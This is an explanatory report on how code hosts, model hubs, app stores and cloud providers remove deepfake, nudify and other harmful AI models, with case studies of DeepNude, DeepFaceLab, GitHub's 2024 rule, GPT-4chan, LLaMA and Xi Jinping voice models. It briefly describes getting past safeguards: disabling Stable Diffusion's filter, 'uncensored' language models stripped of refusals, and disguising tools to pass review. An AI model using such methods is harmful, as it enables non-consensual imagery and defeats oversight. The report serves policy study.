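# How GitHub, Hugging Face, app stores and cloud providers remove harmful AI models and tools

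## What distribution platforms are and what a removal does

A distribution platform is an online service where people publish, find, download or run software and AI models. GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai, the Apple and Google app stores and the large cloud companies each offer some of these functions. Since 2019 these companies have removed whole AI models, code for making fake sexual images or videos of real people (deepfakes), and "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. They have usually acted after press reports or other outside pressure, and mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

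### From developer to user

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let people use the model remotely, as OpenAI did with the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. This let OpenAI filter requests and suspend users. A developer can also release a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and change it, as Stability AI did with its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

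*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the releases of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion came with a licence and a filter against sexual images, but users who downloaded the model could switch off the filter, and nobody could realistically enforce the licence on copies stored on their computers. The researchers know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make fake sexual images of particular people, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them.

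Such modified versions are called derivative models. Some are complete retrained copies. Many are adapters (also known as LoRAs), small add-on files that teach a published model one person's face or one drawing style and don't work on their own. Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models, reported that users trained 446,000 adapters there in 2024. People upload derivatives to the same platforms, where others modify them again or build apps on them.

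Developers distribute AI models and tools to users through four kinds of platform. A code host is a site where developers publish and share source code; GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best known. The code usually trains or runs a model whose weights are stored elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) surveyed image models whose makers advertise them for uses that the large hosting sites prohibit or restrict. They found 1,102 GitHub projects that used such models and only six that held the model files.

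The files are mostly on model hubs, where users upload and download models. Two examples are Civitai and Hugging Face, which hosts models of every type. Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model through their browser. This is a form of hosted inference, in which the model runs on the platform's or provider's servers and the user downloads nothing.

App stores sell or give away finished phone apps. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services rent out the computers on which many of those apps run. Several also keep catalogues of ready-to-use models, and a developer can move a model from a hub to a cloud server with a click or so. (Kamachee and colleagues reserve "distribution platform" for hubs and code hosts. App stores and cloud providers fit a wider sense of the term, since they too deliver the tool, whereas social media sites deliver the finished picture.)

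### One model through the chain

Suppose a company trains an image model, Larkspur, and publishes its weights on a model hub and its code on a code host. Thousands of people download the model. One of them trains an adapter on a few photographs of a woman's face from her social media account and uploads it to the hub. Another user builds a Space that loads the weights and adapter together, so any visitor can type a description and get a picture of her. Somebody else puts the same two files on rented cloud servers, connects a phone app to them and sells subscriptions through an app store.

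| Item and where it sits | What the platform can take down | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, on the model hub | The model's page and files | Every downloaded copy, copies on other hubs, and all the derivatives |
| Code, on the code host | The project and the copies on the same site | Copies on developers' computers and on other hosts; the weights |
| Adapter of her face, on the model hub | The adapter file | Downloaded copies; the base model, with which anyone who has her photographs can make another adapter |
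| Space, on the model hub | The page and the computing behind it | Both files, so that someone else can rebuild the page |
| Phone app, in the app store | The listing, and with it new installations and store payments | The servers, the installed copies, and any website that offers the same service |
| Servers, at the cloud provider | The app maker's account | The files, which the app maker can move to another provider |

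Taking down the Space or the servers cuts off every user immediately, but taking down the weights stops only new downloads from that address, because a downloaded model never needs to contact the hub again. Ordinary use also creates copies elsewhere. Exoscale, a European cloud provider, tells customers that after they import a model from Hugging Face, its service runs from its own stored copy. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes a product that companies use to cache models on their own systems. Deleting a model from the hub would leave both sets of copies in place.

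### The actions open to a platform

*What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists the usual tools of online moderation: removing content, banning users, blocking features and reducing visibility. Platforms that distribute AI models have versions of all these tools and a few others.

- Delete the files, or disable access to them. This need not be permanent. A Hugging Face staff member, no-mad, in *Illegal or restricted content*, told the owner of one Space that staff had flagged it after a private report, that the owner could go on editing it, and that staff would reinstate it once the owner had cleaned up the gallery or added guardrails.
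- Gate the model, so that people have to log in, accept terms or get approval before they download it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* page, the model's author runs the gate, and approval is automatic unless the author changes the setting. A user who hands over a username and email address then gets the files at once. An author can later block that user, but not reach the copy on the user's disk. Gating therefore does little when the author is the problem.
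- Hide the model from search, rankings and recommendations. Hugging Face's content policy of April 2025, of which the monitoring service ConductAtlas keeps a dated copy, includes "unranking". Anyone who has the address can still download the files.
- Suspend the account. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files that one archive site relied on to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so suspensions could reach a lot of material quickly. A new account costs little more than a new email address, though.
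- Stop hosted inference. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* describe a hosted service for running models stored on the hub, and a platform can withdraw a model from such a service while leaving it up for download. This mostly affects people without a powerful computer or the patience to set one up.
- Withhold payment. An app store can stop selling an app's subscriptions, and a hub can cut a creator off from paid features. Much of the money moves elsewhere, however: of the 1,393 outside links that Wang and colleagues extracted from model descriptions, 43% led to sites where creators sell access to their work.

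Platforms can also apply these measures in steps. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists four steps for a model that users have flagged as high risk. The company considers lowering the model's visibility, asking the owner to gate access, asking the owner to make it private, and disabling access. The two middle steps are requests, so they depend on the owner's cooperation.

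A removed page looks the same to outsiders whoever took it down. The platform may have enforced its own rules or acted on a legal notice, or the uploader may have withdrawn the material. The developer of DeepNude, a program that made fake nudes of women, withdrew it in 2019 within days of its exposure in the press, before any platform had made a decision about it. GitHub had to decide only when other people posted copies there. In October 2020, GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online video, after the American record industry's trade association sent a copyright notice, and restored it the following month. Gorwa and Veale (2023) discuss both episodes in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, a study of how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai police AI models.

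The reason for a removal determines what can happen next. An uploader who withdrew a model can put it back at any time. Copyright notices have a set procedure for replying. On Hugging Face, according to ConductAtlas, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action after a valid counter-notice. Someone who has broken a platform's own rules mostly has to rely on whatever appeal the platform offers, although some countries' laws now add rights for uploaders and for the people shown in images.

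### Content and tool at once

A moderator can look at a photograph to check whether it breaks a rule such as GitHub's, which covers pornographic pictures and non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII (sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent, including synthetic ones). Looking at a file of model weights doesn't show whether it breaks the rule. Gorwa, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and Veale, who works on digital regulation at University College London, argue that AI systems are among the hardest things platforms have had to govern because they can contain content and are also open-ended tools. The adapter in the example holds a likeness of one woman, much as a photograph does, but what it produces depends on what each user types.

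Platforms have no easy rule for deciding which models to remove. A platform that treats a model as content has to work out what the model contains, while one that treats it as a tool has to judge its use. Gorwa and Veale distinguish intended, realised and potential use. A ban based on potential use would remove most capable open image models, because they can be modified to make sexual fakes, even though people mainly use them for other things. Judging realised use seems fairer, but the evidence comes after the harm, and a hub can see only downloads, not the images people make on their own computers. The exception is hosted inference, where the platform's own machines produce the images.

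That leaves intended use, which is the basis of the purpose test. This rule bans a tool for what its makers design or market it to do, not for what it is able to do. GitHub bars any project built to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or NCII with AI tools, and any that would "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so. Its staff judge a project in context and may consider its configuration, marketing, README (the description on its front page), the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review by experts, lists a similar safeguard for open-weight models, which is platform terms for removing models that people have modified for harmful purposes.

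A purpose test lets platforms keep dual-use software, which has legitimate as well as harmful uses, and staff can apply the test without running the software. Its weakness is that developers write most of the evidence. When GitHub's rule took effect in 2024, the company told one project that it hoped the code would stay public, and that it expected projects to remove links to sites that promote and distribute NCII. Removing a link does not change what the code can do. In the Larkspur example, a Space with a gallery of sexual pictures would fail the test immediately, but the adapter it uses might well pass if uploaded as a "portrait style" with a few innocent samples.

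It is hard to know how many models get through in this way. Wang and colleagues found 23,947 image models on eight hubs that openly advertised a prohibited or restricted use, and 66 of those had disguised spellings of sensitive words in their names. But the count is based on the models' descriptions, so it would leave out a harmful model with a bland description.

In a 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face described a broader approach that weighs where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) also makes consent a core value, including consent to how a person's identity is represented. Read literally, that standard would cover the adapter regardless of its description. It also leaves more to staff judgement and makes decisions harder to predict.

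### Three questions for every removal

A platform may not treat similar cases alike. In November 2023 the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face had removed AI models that made Xi Jinping sing but not models that did the same with Joe Biden. There may be a reason for such a difference, such as a complaint about only one of them, but users cannot find it in the rule. Rules also differ between platforms. Wang and colleagues had to pool the policies of seven hubs to get their list of harmful uses, and a model that breaks the rules on one hub may be acceptable on another.

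Evasion concerns whether removed material reappears, where, and how hard it then is to find. In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people and gave uploaders a short period before the removals. 404 Media found that users copied the models to Hugging Face during that period. Wang and colleagues identified 8,318 models with a prohibited or restricted use on one archive site, and Civitai had already banned 997 (12%) of them. The share of all banned models that survive somewhere is unknown, as is the number of people who still find them.

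The legitimacy of a removal depends on who decided it, under what rule and with what right of appeal. GitHub published its draft rule in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) and took public comments for 30 days before adopting it. Hugging Face's *Moderation* page tells users that reporting a model opens a public discussion, which leaves a record but may deter someone who would rather not draw attention to fake nudes of herself. An uploader who disagrees with Hugging Face's decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body. Civitai, by contrast, adopted its ban under pressure from payment processors, which had no dealings with the uploaders or the people whose faces the models copied.

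## GitHub and the code for sexual deepfakes

In July 2019 GitHub removed several copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images of women. Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, had reported on the program the month before, when its anonymous creator was selling it for $50. By the time he withdrew it, other people had copies. One GitHub repository (a project's files and their history) contained a version rebuilt by reverse engineering. Another contained the core algorithm without the user interface.

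A GitHub spokesperson told Motherboard that the company did not proactively monitor what users posted but did investigate reports of abuse. GitHub had disabled the code under a broad reading of its rule against sexually obscene content, which dealt with pornographic material on the site and did not mention software that makes sexual pictures out of other people's photographs. The American journalism institute Poynter (2019) reported that GitHub would remove all open-source versions of DeepNude, but the statement Motherboard quoted concerned a project that GitHub had already disabled and contained no promise about later copies.

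DeepNude was also a small part of the deepfake code on the site. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* describes a 2019 study in which the company Deeptrace traced most amateur deepfakes to eight GitHub repositories, all versions of one Reddit user's face-swapping code. Users had given the top two more than 25,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

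### DeepFaceLab and the campaign against GitHub

By 2022 the leading face-swapping project was DeepFaceLab, which Ivan Perov maintained on GitHub. It had many legitimate users. Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’* found that it had been used in a Kendrick Lamar music video and a web series by the creators of South Park, and that dozens of research papers cited it. But its GitHub page also linked repeatedly to MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for sexual deepfakes made without consent. The main guide to the software was on that site's forum, so people who wanted to learn it for film effects had to go there too.

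A GitHub spokesperson told Vice that the company now did some proactive screening for obscene content, a change from 2019. However, its rules allowed software with adult uses as long as the project posted nothing obscene on GitHub itself. DeepFaceLab could easily meet that standard because the pornography was on another site. Nikolay Chervoniy, one of its developers, defended the links to the forum, saying it had the most complete guide and that the developers were not responsible for how people used the tool.

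The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, put GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen" list in 2023 and again in April 2024. In its letter to the company, NCOSE (2024) asked for a ban on all repositories, public or private, for making sexual deepfakes, nudify tools or AI pornography. It also wanted GitHub to ban tools that collect pornographic images in bulk, moderate proactively and restrict what minors could see. Some of the letter's claims are stronger than others:

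- NCOSE reported a 20% rise in "nudification" repositories, from 54 in May 2023 to 68 in February 2024. Those numbers give a rise of 26%. The letter does not explain how the researchers counted, and the total is small enough that a change in search method could account for the difference.
- NCOSE repeated that DeepFaceLab was behind about 95% of deepfakes. The figure comes from the project's own GitHub page, and Vice could not verify it.
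- The group's 2023 letter called DeepFaceLab's creator a founder of MrDeepFakes. Vice documented close cooperation: Perov posted on the forum, and an online listing of a paper about the software named the site's operator as a co-author. That falls short of showing that he founded the site.
- NCOSE found DeepNude code still on GitHub in February 2024, and screenshots in the letter support this. It called one copy the original source code, which is harder to establish, since people had been posting reconstructions since 2019.

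According to the letter, NCOSE filed numerous reports through GitHub's reporting form in November 2023, followed up on each in December, and received only an automated reply that staff were investigating. This is NCOSE's account alone, but if it is accurate, it matters more than any of the percentages, because a company that relies largely on reports to find abusive projects has to answer them.

### The 2024 rule

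About a week after NCOSE published its list, GitHub proposed the rule on synthetic media, and NCOSE later claimed credit. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* describes a change made "quietly" in May 2024, although GitHub had announced the proposal on its blog and opened it to comment. GitHub instead attributed the proposal to the year's elections, several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes and the bills that followed them. A week is a short time to draft a rule, but NCOSE had been writing to the company for a year, so its campaign may have had some influence.

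GitHub modelled its deepfake rule on its malware policy, which it had revised in 2021. That policy lets security researchers publish code that exploits a flaw, since others need it to build defences, but forbids using GitHub for live attacks. The deepfake rule is likewise meant to keep research and general-purpose tools and remove projects aimed at abuse.

The 2024 text barred any project "designed for" making NCII or disinformation with synthetic media, and any that would "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" doing so. "Designed for" covers what the makers built, while "encourage" and "promote" cover how they present it. "Support" is much broader. Any capable image generator supports making fake nudes in the ordinary sense of the word, so a strict reading could have led GitHub to remove Stable Diffusion's code.

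A GitHub staff member rejected that reading in the public comment thread, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, writing that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion or the general-purpose software built to work with it. The blog post contains a similar but vaguer promise. But neither the 2024 rule nor the current version includes this exemption, so developers of general tools depend on GitHub's staff continuing to read "support" narrowly.

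By May 2026 GitHub had rewritten the rule, keeping the five verbs.

| | April 2024 proposal | Page as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Synthetic or manipulated media | Large language models "or any other synthetic or manipulated media tools" |
| Forbidden output | NCII; misinformation and disinformation | NCII; child sexual abuse material; violent extremist propaganda |
| Evidence | Nothing in the announced text; staff said in the thread that they look at context | A list of factors, from configuration and marketing to outside links and the maintainers' support |

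The new wording covers child sexual abuse material, which addresses part of NCOSE's complaint. The group had objected that GitHub scanned for such images but tolerated software that people had used to make them. The wording applies to that software, but only if its purpose or presentation suggests it is meant for making such images.

With disinformation removed, the rule no longer covers a project built to fake a politician's speech unless the output is also sexual or extremist, so GitHub would need another rule to act against one. GitHub gives no reason for the change on the page. One commenter in 2024 had asked who would decide what counts as misinformation, and a company that moderates code is not well placed to answer that. Consent to a sexual image can also be hard to check, but it depends on whether a particular person agreed.

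### Objections in the comment thread

The commenters were mostly developers, and most were hostile. Several of their objections were good ones.

One asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else", comparing the case to sex toys that shops sell as massagers. GitHub replied that staff consider the context of a project, how its makers describe its intended use, and other factors. A dishonest developer can rewrite the description, but a project with a neutral README may still link to an abuse forum or have settings that make sense only for undressing people. A developer who removes those too will probably pass review.

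Another commenter thought the exemption for general-purpose tools would make the rule largely ineffective, since people commonly use Stable Diffusion and small add-on models to make sexual deepfakes. GitHub staff replied that removing the specialised projects would significantly limit the supply of "tools configured for harm to a mass audience". This argument has some merit, because assembling a general model, an add-on model and a set of instructions takes more work than downloading a finished nudify tool. But the difference has shrunk as general models have improved, and GitHub's rule works best against older tools such as small face-swapping programs. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a shift from those programs to large open-weight image models, which people have adapted into tens of thousands of variants for making NCII.

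Some people wanted GitHub to police the finished images and leave the tools alone, but the images mostly circulate on other sites, so GitHub would have had little to police. One user complained that GitHub was inconsistent because it had refused for years to remove video game cheats, which the user thought had no good use at all. Staff thanked the user for the feedback and said they were making no further policy changes, which another participant rightly called "a non-answer". A principle against tools made only for harm would also apply to game cheats, so GitHub was judging which harms are serious enough to justify removing a tool, and it could have said so.

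The threat to research is harder to assess. One developer of face-replacement software announced that the work would go only to paying customers because of the rule, and warned that people who build deepfake detectors would lose training material. GitHub said this was not its intention. Detector builders need examples of new methods, but they don't have to get them from a project that also directs its users to an abuse site.

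*Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024), an article by GitHub staff, confirms that none of the comments changed the text of the rule, which took effect on May 21, 2024. The consultation led GitHub to clarify the exemption for general tools and some other points, which helped anyone who read the thread, but the public had no part in the decision.

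### What happened to DeepFaceLab

Shortly before GitHub announced that the rule was in force, Perov wrote in the thread that the company would remove DeepFaceLab in three days, although its page had no direct links to intimate content. A staff member replied that GitHub had approached him cooperatively and could give him more time. GitHub wanted the page to drop its links to MrDeepFakes. Perov protested that the links led only to the forum and that nothing protected the project from another new policy a year later.

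NCOSE, which counted 38,000 stars for DeepFaceLab in 2023, lists it among the repositories that GitHub later removed. Later evidence shows that any removal was temporary or incomplete. In April 2025, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reported it on GitHub with 17,200 stars. A May 2025 Ars Technica article, reposted by the blog About Deepfakes (2025), said the repository had been archived since the previous November, so nobody could edit it but anyone could still copy it. The drop in stars suggests that the repository went offline for a while and came back, though neither source reports this.

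The outcome follows from the purpose test, since a page without the links promotes less even if the software is unchanged. Removing the links still had one effect, because GitHub had been sending visitors to the abuse site MrDeepFakes. NCOSE, citing web-traffic data, had ranked GitHub among the site's top ten sources of referrals in February 2024. MrDeepFakes stayed online for a year after the rule and closed in May 2025. According to a notice quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), a "critical service provider" had ended its service and the site had lost data.

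Tucker and colleagues write that GitHub took down some projects aimed specifically at NCII or disinformation and let the owners of others make changes, but they give no numbers. GitHub warned Perov, talked with him and offered him more time, but other users have had less. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that GitHub had hidden the accounts of three people who work in online investigation or security, all of whom said they had no warning. One of them, Roelof Temmingh, was compiling a list of research tools when his page disappeared from public view. He could still log in and edit it, which matches what Tucker and colleagues call flagging, a measure GitHub typically uses against spam. Spam needs quick treatment, so some difference is reasonable, but the maker of a leading deepfake tool got a better hearing than people who had posted lists of links.

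### Forks, clones and whole repositories

A fork is a copy of a repository under another user's GitHub account, while a clone is a copy on someone's own computer. GitHub can disable forks but not clones, and the owner of a clone can upload the code again under a new name or to a different code host. Perov said immediately that he might need to look for another code host.

Forks make up much of the problem. NCOSE's 2024 letter mentions 68 nudification repositories and more than 4,000 forks of DeepNude-type projects. One copy it cites was in an account whose name suggests it held thousands of repositories for software testing, so some copies probably persist even though nobody chose to preserve a nudify tool.

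Tucker and colleagues explain that under GitHub's copyright procedure, staff confirm that each fork contains the infringing material before disabling it. This check is harder for deepfake tools, because a copied file infringes copyright wherever it is, but the purpose test depends on what surrounds the code. If GitHub disabled a repository because its README offered to undress women, a fork with identical code and a README about "image restoration" would need its own assessment and might be allowed to stay up.

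GitHub also dislikes automated matching. Tucker and colleagues argue that programmers often write the same code independently and that open-source licences encourage copying, so filters would flag a lot of innocent work. GitHub campaigned on these grounds against the upload filters in a draft EU copyright law, and the final version exempted code-sharing platforms. The argument is strong for fragments of code but much weaker for complete copies of a repository that staff have already judged abusive. GitHub could search for those copies with few false alarms and have a person check the results.

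Once staff find a harmful project, they also have to act on the repository as a whole. They cannot edit or hide a single file, partly because changing someone's code could break other software that uses it. Tucker and colleagues describe disabling a repository as a step to avoid unless necessary. GitHub can instead make users log in, put a warning in front of the project, keep it out of recommendations, block it in one country or restrict it to its collaborators. These milder measures suit a dual-use project with a doubtful audience, but they would do little about a finished nudify tool, whose users are willing to click through a warning.

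Experience gives GitHub reason to be cautious about removing code. In March 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression library. GitHub disabled the project to stop people downloading the dangerous versions, which also made it harder for security researchers to study the attack. Concern about breaking other people's software is a good reason for care with general libraries, but little other software is likely to depend on a nudify tool, so that concern is hardly a reason to keep copies of DeepNude.

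GitHub can remove code in bulk when the law requires it. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that 2,661 copyright notices affected 47,228 repositories in 2025, about 18 per notice. A copyright owner can identify the copies and send a notice with legal force, but a woman shown in a fake nude usually owns no rights in the code that made it, so her complaint about the tool goes through the abuse-report form.

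### What remained in 2025

A year after the rule took effect, deepfake code was still easy to find. Ding and Suresh ran a quick search on GitHub in 2025 and got about 7,200 repositories. They say a majority generate sexual content, but the source they cite is NCOSE's 2023 letter, which predates both the rule and their search. A plain keyword search also returns detectors, datasets and student projects, so the 7,200 results show how visible the subject is on GitHub rather than how many abusive tools the site hosts. The 1,102 GitHub projects in the survey by Wang and colleagues are a firmer measure, because the researchers looked at which models each project used.

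Ding and Suresh also looked at another popular face-swapping project, which has a stated policy of "zero tolerance" for sexual content, and found no real technical barrier to making such content. A statement like this takes developers little effort to write and probably helps a project under GitHub's rule, since staff consider documentation, among other things.

### Code that removes a language model's safeguards

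In 2024 a commenter asked whether the rule would affect uncensored models, meaning language models altered to stop them refusing harmful requests, or the techniques for producing them. Staff answered that it generally would not prohibit such models, or code and documentation for uncensoring models for research, but would prohibit a project made specifically for NCII or disinformation. They acknowledged grey areas and mentioned the right to appeal.

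The current rule names large language models but still prohibits only projects aimed at child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Code that removes a model's refusals in general can therefore stay on GitHub, while a project that offers the same code for writing terrorist recruitment material breaks the rule, even though the two might produce identical models. The case for hosting such code at all belongs with the debate over so-called abliterated models on Hugging Face, where people publish the altered weights themselves.

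## Four removals of whole models, 2022 to 2024

GitHub's disputes were mostly about code that trained or ran a model. Disputes over weights are harder to settle because the file works on its own and thousands of people may have it before anyone complains. Between 2022 and 2024, users lost access to four well-known models on Hugging Face or GitHub. A different party started each case: Hugging Face's staff, the company that owned the weights, the author of voice software, and the uploader.

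| Model | Who started the removal | Ground | First copies elsewhere | Can people get it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Hugging Face, after researchers objected | No specific rule | Before Hugging Face made its block permanent | Not from the original page, which Hugging Face blocked "indefinitely"; probably from copies made in 2022 |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Meta | Copyright | Before Meta's first notice | Almost certainly, since nobody can recall a torrent |
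| Xi Jinping singing voice, 2023 | Author of the voice software | Software's terms of use; ban on impersonation | The upload was itself a copy | The page was still disabled in November 2025; a similar model was up a year earlier |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway, the uploader | None needed | Within nine days | Yes, from re-uploads |

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an open language model, on a published set of more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, his bots then wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days. The board's users did not know at first that they were arguing with a machine. Kilcher uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where visitors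 could also try the model on its page.

Hugging Face had no content policy at the time. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, its 2021 terms of service let it remove anything it had a concern about. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, announced in a public thread, *Decision to Post*, that the model could stay if Kilcher clearly warned people about its problems and the text box was removed. Delangue disliked the experiment on 4chan but thought the model was useful to researchers. It had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which suggested a weakness in the test.

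Commenters quickly pointed out that this compromise was flawed because the text box produced one message at a time, whereas anyone with the weights could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. A doctor who worked on safety research suggested copying the system for medical data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. Hugging Face rushed out a gating feature it had been developing, switched it on for GPT-4chan, and then stopped downloads altogether.

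Staff explained the decision in *Conditions for availability*, a thread Kilcher opened to ask how he could get the model back. They had weighed open research against the spread of sexist, racist and similar content, and had hoped to settle the matter with him. When time ran out, they gave priority to the concern about harm. They later made the block indefinite because they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research.

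That reason would rule out gating for any model, since a gate cannot control what people do with a file once they have it. Hugging Face still kept the feature, and by 2023 the makers of the code-writing model StarCoder were using it to require users to accept a licence and share their contact details. Presumably staff thought GPT-4chan's likely misuse was worse, but they did not say how harmful a model must be before gating is not enough.

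Kilcher offered to accept any warning or registration scheme. He also challenged his critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, or a list of swear words, did not. He had a point about capability, since the base model and the training posts were both public and anyone with the skill could repeat the work. But GPT-4chan produced abuse even when users didn't ask for it. One user gave it four harmless texts and got offensive replies to three, which is a tiny test but consistent with the model's training data. A finished model also means that harassers don't have to train their own.

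Another critic wrote that "a model is a tool", like a knife, and accused Hugging Face of thought policing. The comparison works better for GPT-J than for a version distinguished by writing like 4chan. GPT-4chan did have a legitimate use, though. Researchers were asking Kilcher for access, and one group later said it was exploring the model as the basis for a hate-speech detector.

More than 1,000 people had downloaded the model before Hugging Face blocked it, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. One user had already copied the files to other sites and announced it in the thread. Delangue told Kilcher not to put download links on the model's page, and to delete the checksums (short codes for verifying a downloaded file) he had listed for people using the copies. He let Kilcher keep a link to his own website. Hugging Face tried only to stop its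 own pages from leading people to the model.

The best chance to prevent the copies came before the release. Delangue had said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of the experiment if he had asked. A colleague later disclosed that Kilcher had contacted staff a few weeks beforehand, and wrote that staff should have asked him to delay the release.

Hugging Face published its first content policy in August 2022. The policy set rules for "human" content, such as comments, but provided only for public discussion of models and datasets, with no stated principles for judging them. That discussion process was in effect the one the company had just used for GPT-4chan.

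### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted the whole package on 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another without a central host. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests.

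Meta quickly sent Hugging Face a takedown request, listed with the date March 6 in *Takedown notices*, Hugging Face's public index of the requests it has received. The file behind that entry is 161 bytes, enough for a sentence or two, so the public cannot learn much from it about what Meta wanted removed.

GitHub publishes takedown notices in full, including Meta (2023). On March 20 of that year, a contractor for Meta complained about a project for downloading LLaMA. The project had hundreds of forks, and the contractor wrote that, judging by a sample, most of them infringed in the same way. Because the project and its forks made up more than 100 repositories, GitHub accepted this and acted against all 403.

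Meta's legal claim was weak. Its notice identified its property by the model's name and a link to the announcement. Whether copyright covers model weights is doubtful, because an automatic process sets the numbers and copyright traditionally protects what people write. GitHub didn't have to decide this, because American law protects a host from liability if it acts promptly on a valid notice, and leaves the dispute to the parties. Meta's position was also awkward. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarises a Business Insider report that the company had relied on copyright here while arguing against its use by others.

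Removing the 403 repositories took away a convenient way to download the weights, but it didn't affect the torrent or the copies on people's computers. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risk and whether it had sent takedown notices. In the letter, posted on Hawley's website (Hawley, 2023), they argue that bad actors will always have access to a model like LLaMA once it is public. They also thought open release had real benefits, including outside research on safeguards, and asked, among other things, why Meta had not offered access through its own servers.

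Stanford researchers built a chatbot, Alpaca, from Meta's LLaMA model and soon took it offline themselves because, according to the senators, it gave false and troubling answers.

In July 2023 Meta released a successor, LLaMA 2, with open weights, and it was soon available on Hugging Face. The licence ended for anyone who used the model to improve another one or who brought a copyright claim over LLaMA against Meta. So for a few months the March notices had protected Meta's right to set the terms, but they had not stopped the public from getting a model of this kind. The original LLaMA is now mostly of historical interest, since Meta and others have published much better models.

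### Xi Jinping's singing voice

Hugging Face rewrote its content policy in June 2023, dropping the division between human and technical content. The new policy restricted content that violates "an applicable License". By then, licences for AI models had begun to limit how people could use the models, as well as how they could copy them. Hugging Face promoted the OpenRAIL family, which forbids uses such as trying to predict who will commit crimes, and the share of its models with these licences rose from 0.5% to nearly 10% between September 2022 and January 2023. The new wording let staff remove a model for breaking licence conditions written by someone outside the company, even if that person had not complained.

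Hugging Face disabled two projects that made Xi Jinping, China's president, sing. One was a voice model, and the other was named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock him. Both were made with so-vits-svc, open-source software that converts one singing voice into another. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a thread on the voice model's page, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond wrote that the software's terms banned political and religious activities and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. He disabled the model "until further review" and invited objections. A user named arcadiaaa123 then reported the second project in *Legal issue(s)*, quoting the same clause, and staff disabled it for the same reasons.

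404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site still hosted models doing essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. Impersonation as a ground for removal doesn't explain this difference in treatment. It applies to any real person who hasn't consented, and there is no sign that Biden had, so Hugging Face should have removed the Biden models too if it took that ground seriously.

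The licence ground might account for it. Terms attached to so-vits-svc could not bind someone who made a Biden model with different software. They would bind a Biden model made with so-vits-svc, but Hugging Face had complaints in front of it only about Xi. Gorwa and Veale could not tell who was behind the August 2023 notice. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* folder later labelled it as coming from the software's author. (One of the examples that angry users cited, a model imitating Biden's tweets, is a weak comparison, since it produced text and had nothing to do with singing software.)

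In 2024 users reported another Xi voice model, made with a different program. One of them, frankerpy, argued in *Legal issue(s)* that it used the leader's image and personal information without his consent. No staff member replied in the thread, and in November 2024 Hugging Face still offered the model, with three reports open. So the licence, and a complaint from someone with a claim to enforce it, probably decided the 2023 cases. The later case also counts against the theory that Hugging Face was protecting Xi in particular. Staff had cited a rule on consent when removing an earlier model but did not apply it to this one.

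The licence was a weak basis for the removal. One user pointed out that so-vits-svc carried the AGPL, a free-software licence, and argued that a ban on political use contradicted it. The AGPL lets recipients ignore many added restrictions, so the clause may have had no legal force. Gorwa and Veale object more broadly that mocking a head of state is legitimate satire under international human rights norms, regardless of Chinese law. GitHub handled a similar request differently. In 2021 a Beijing industry association asked it to remove Xi speech synthesisers for harming national honour, but many remained accessible from Europe.

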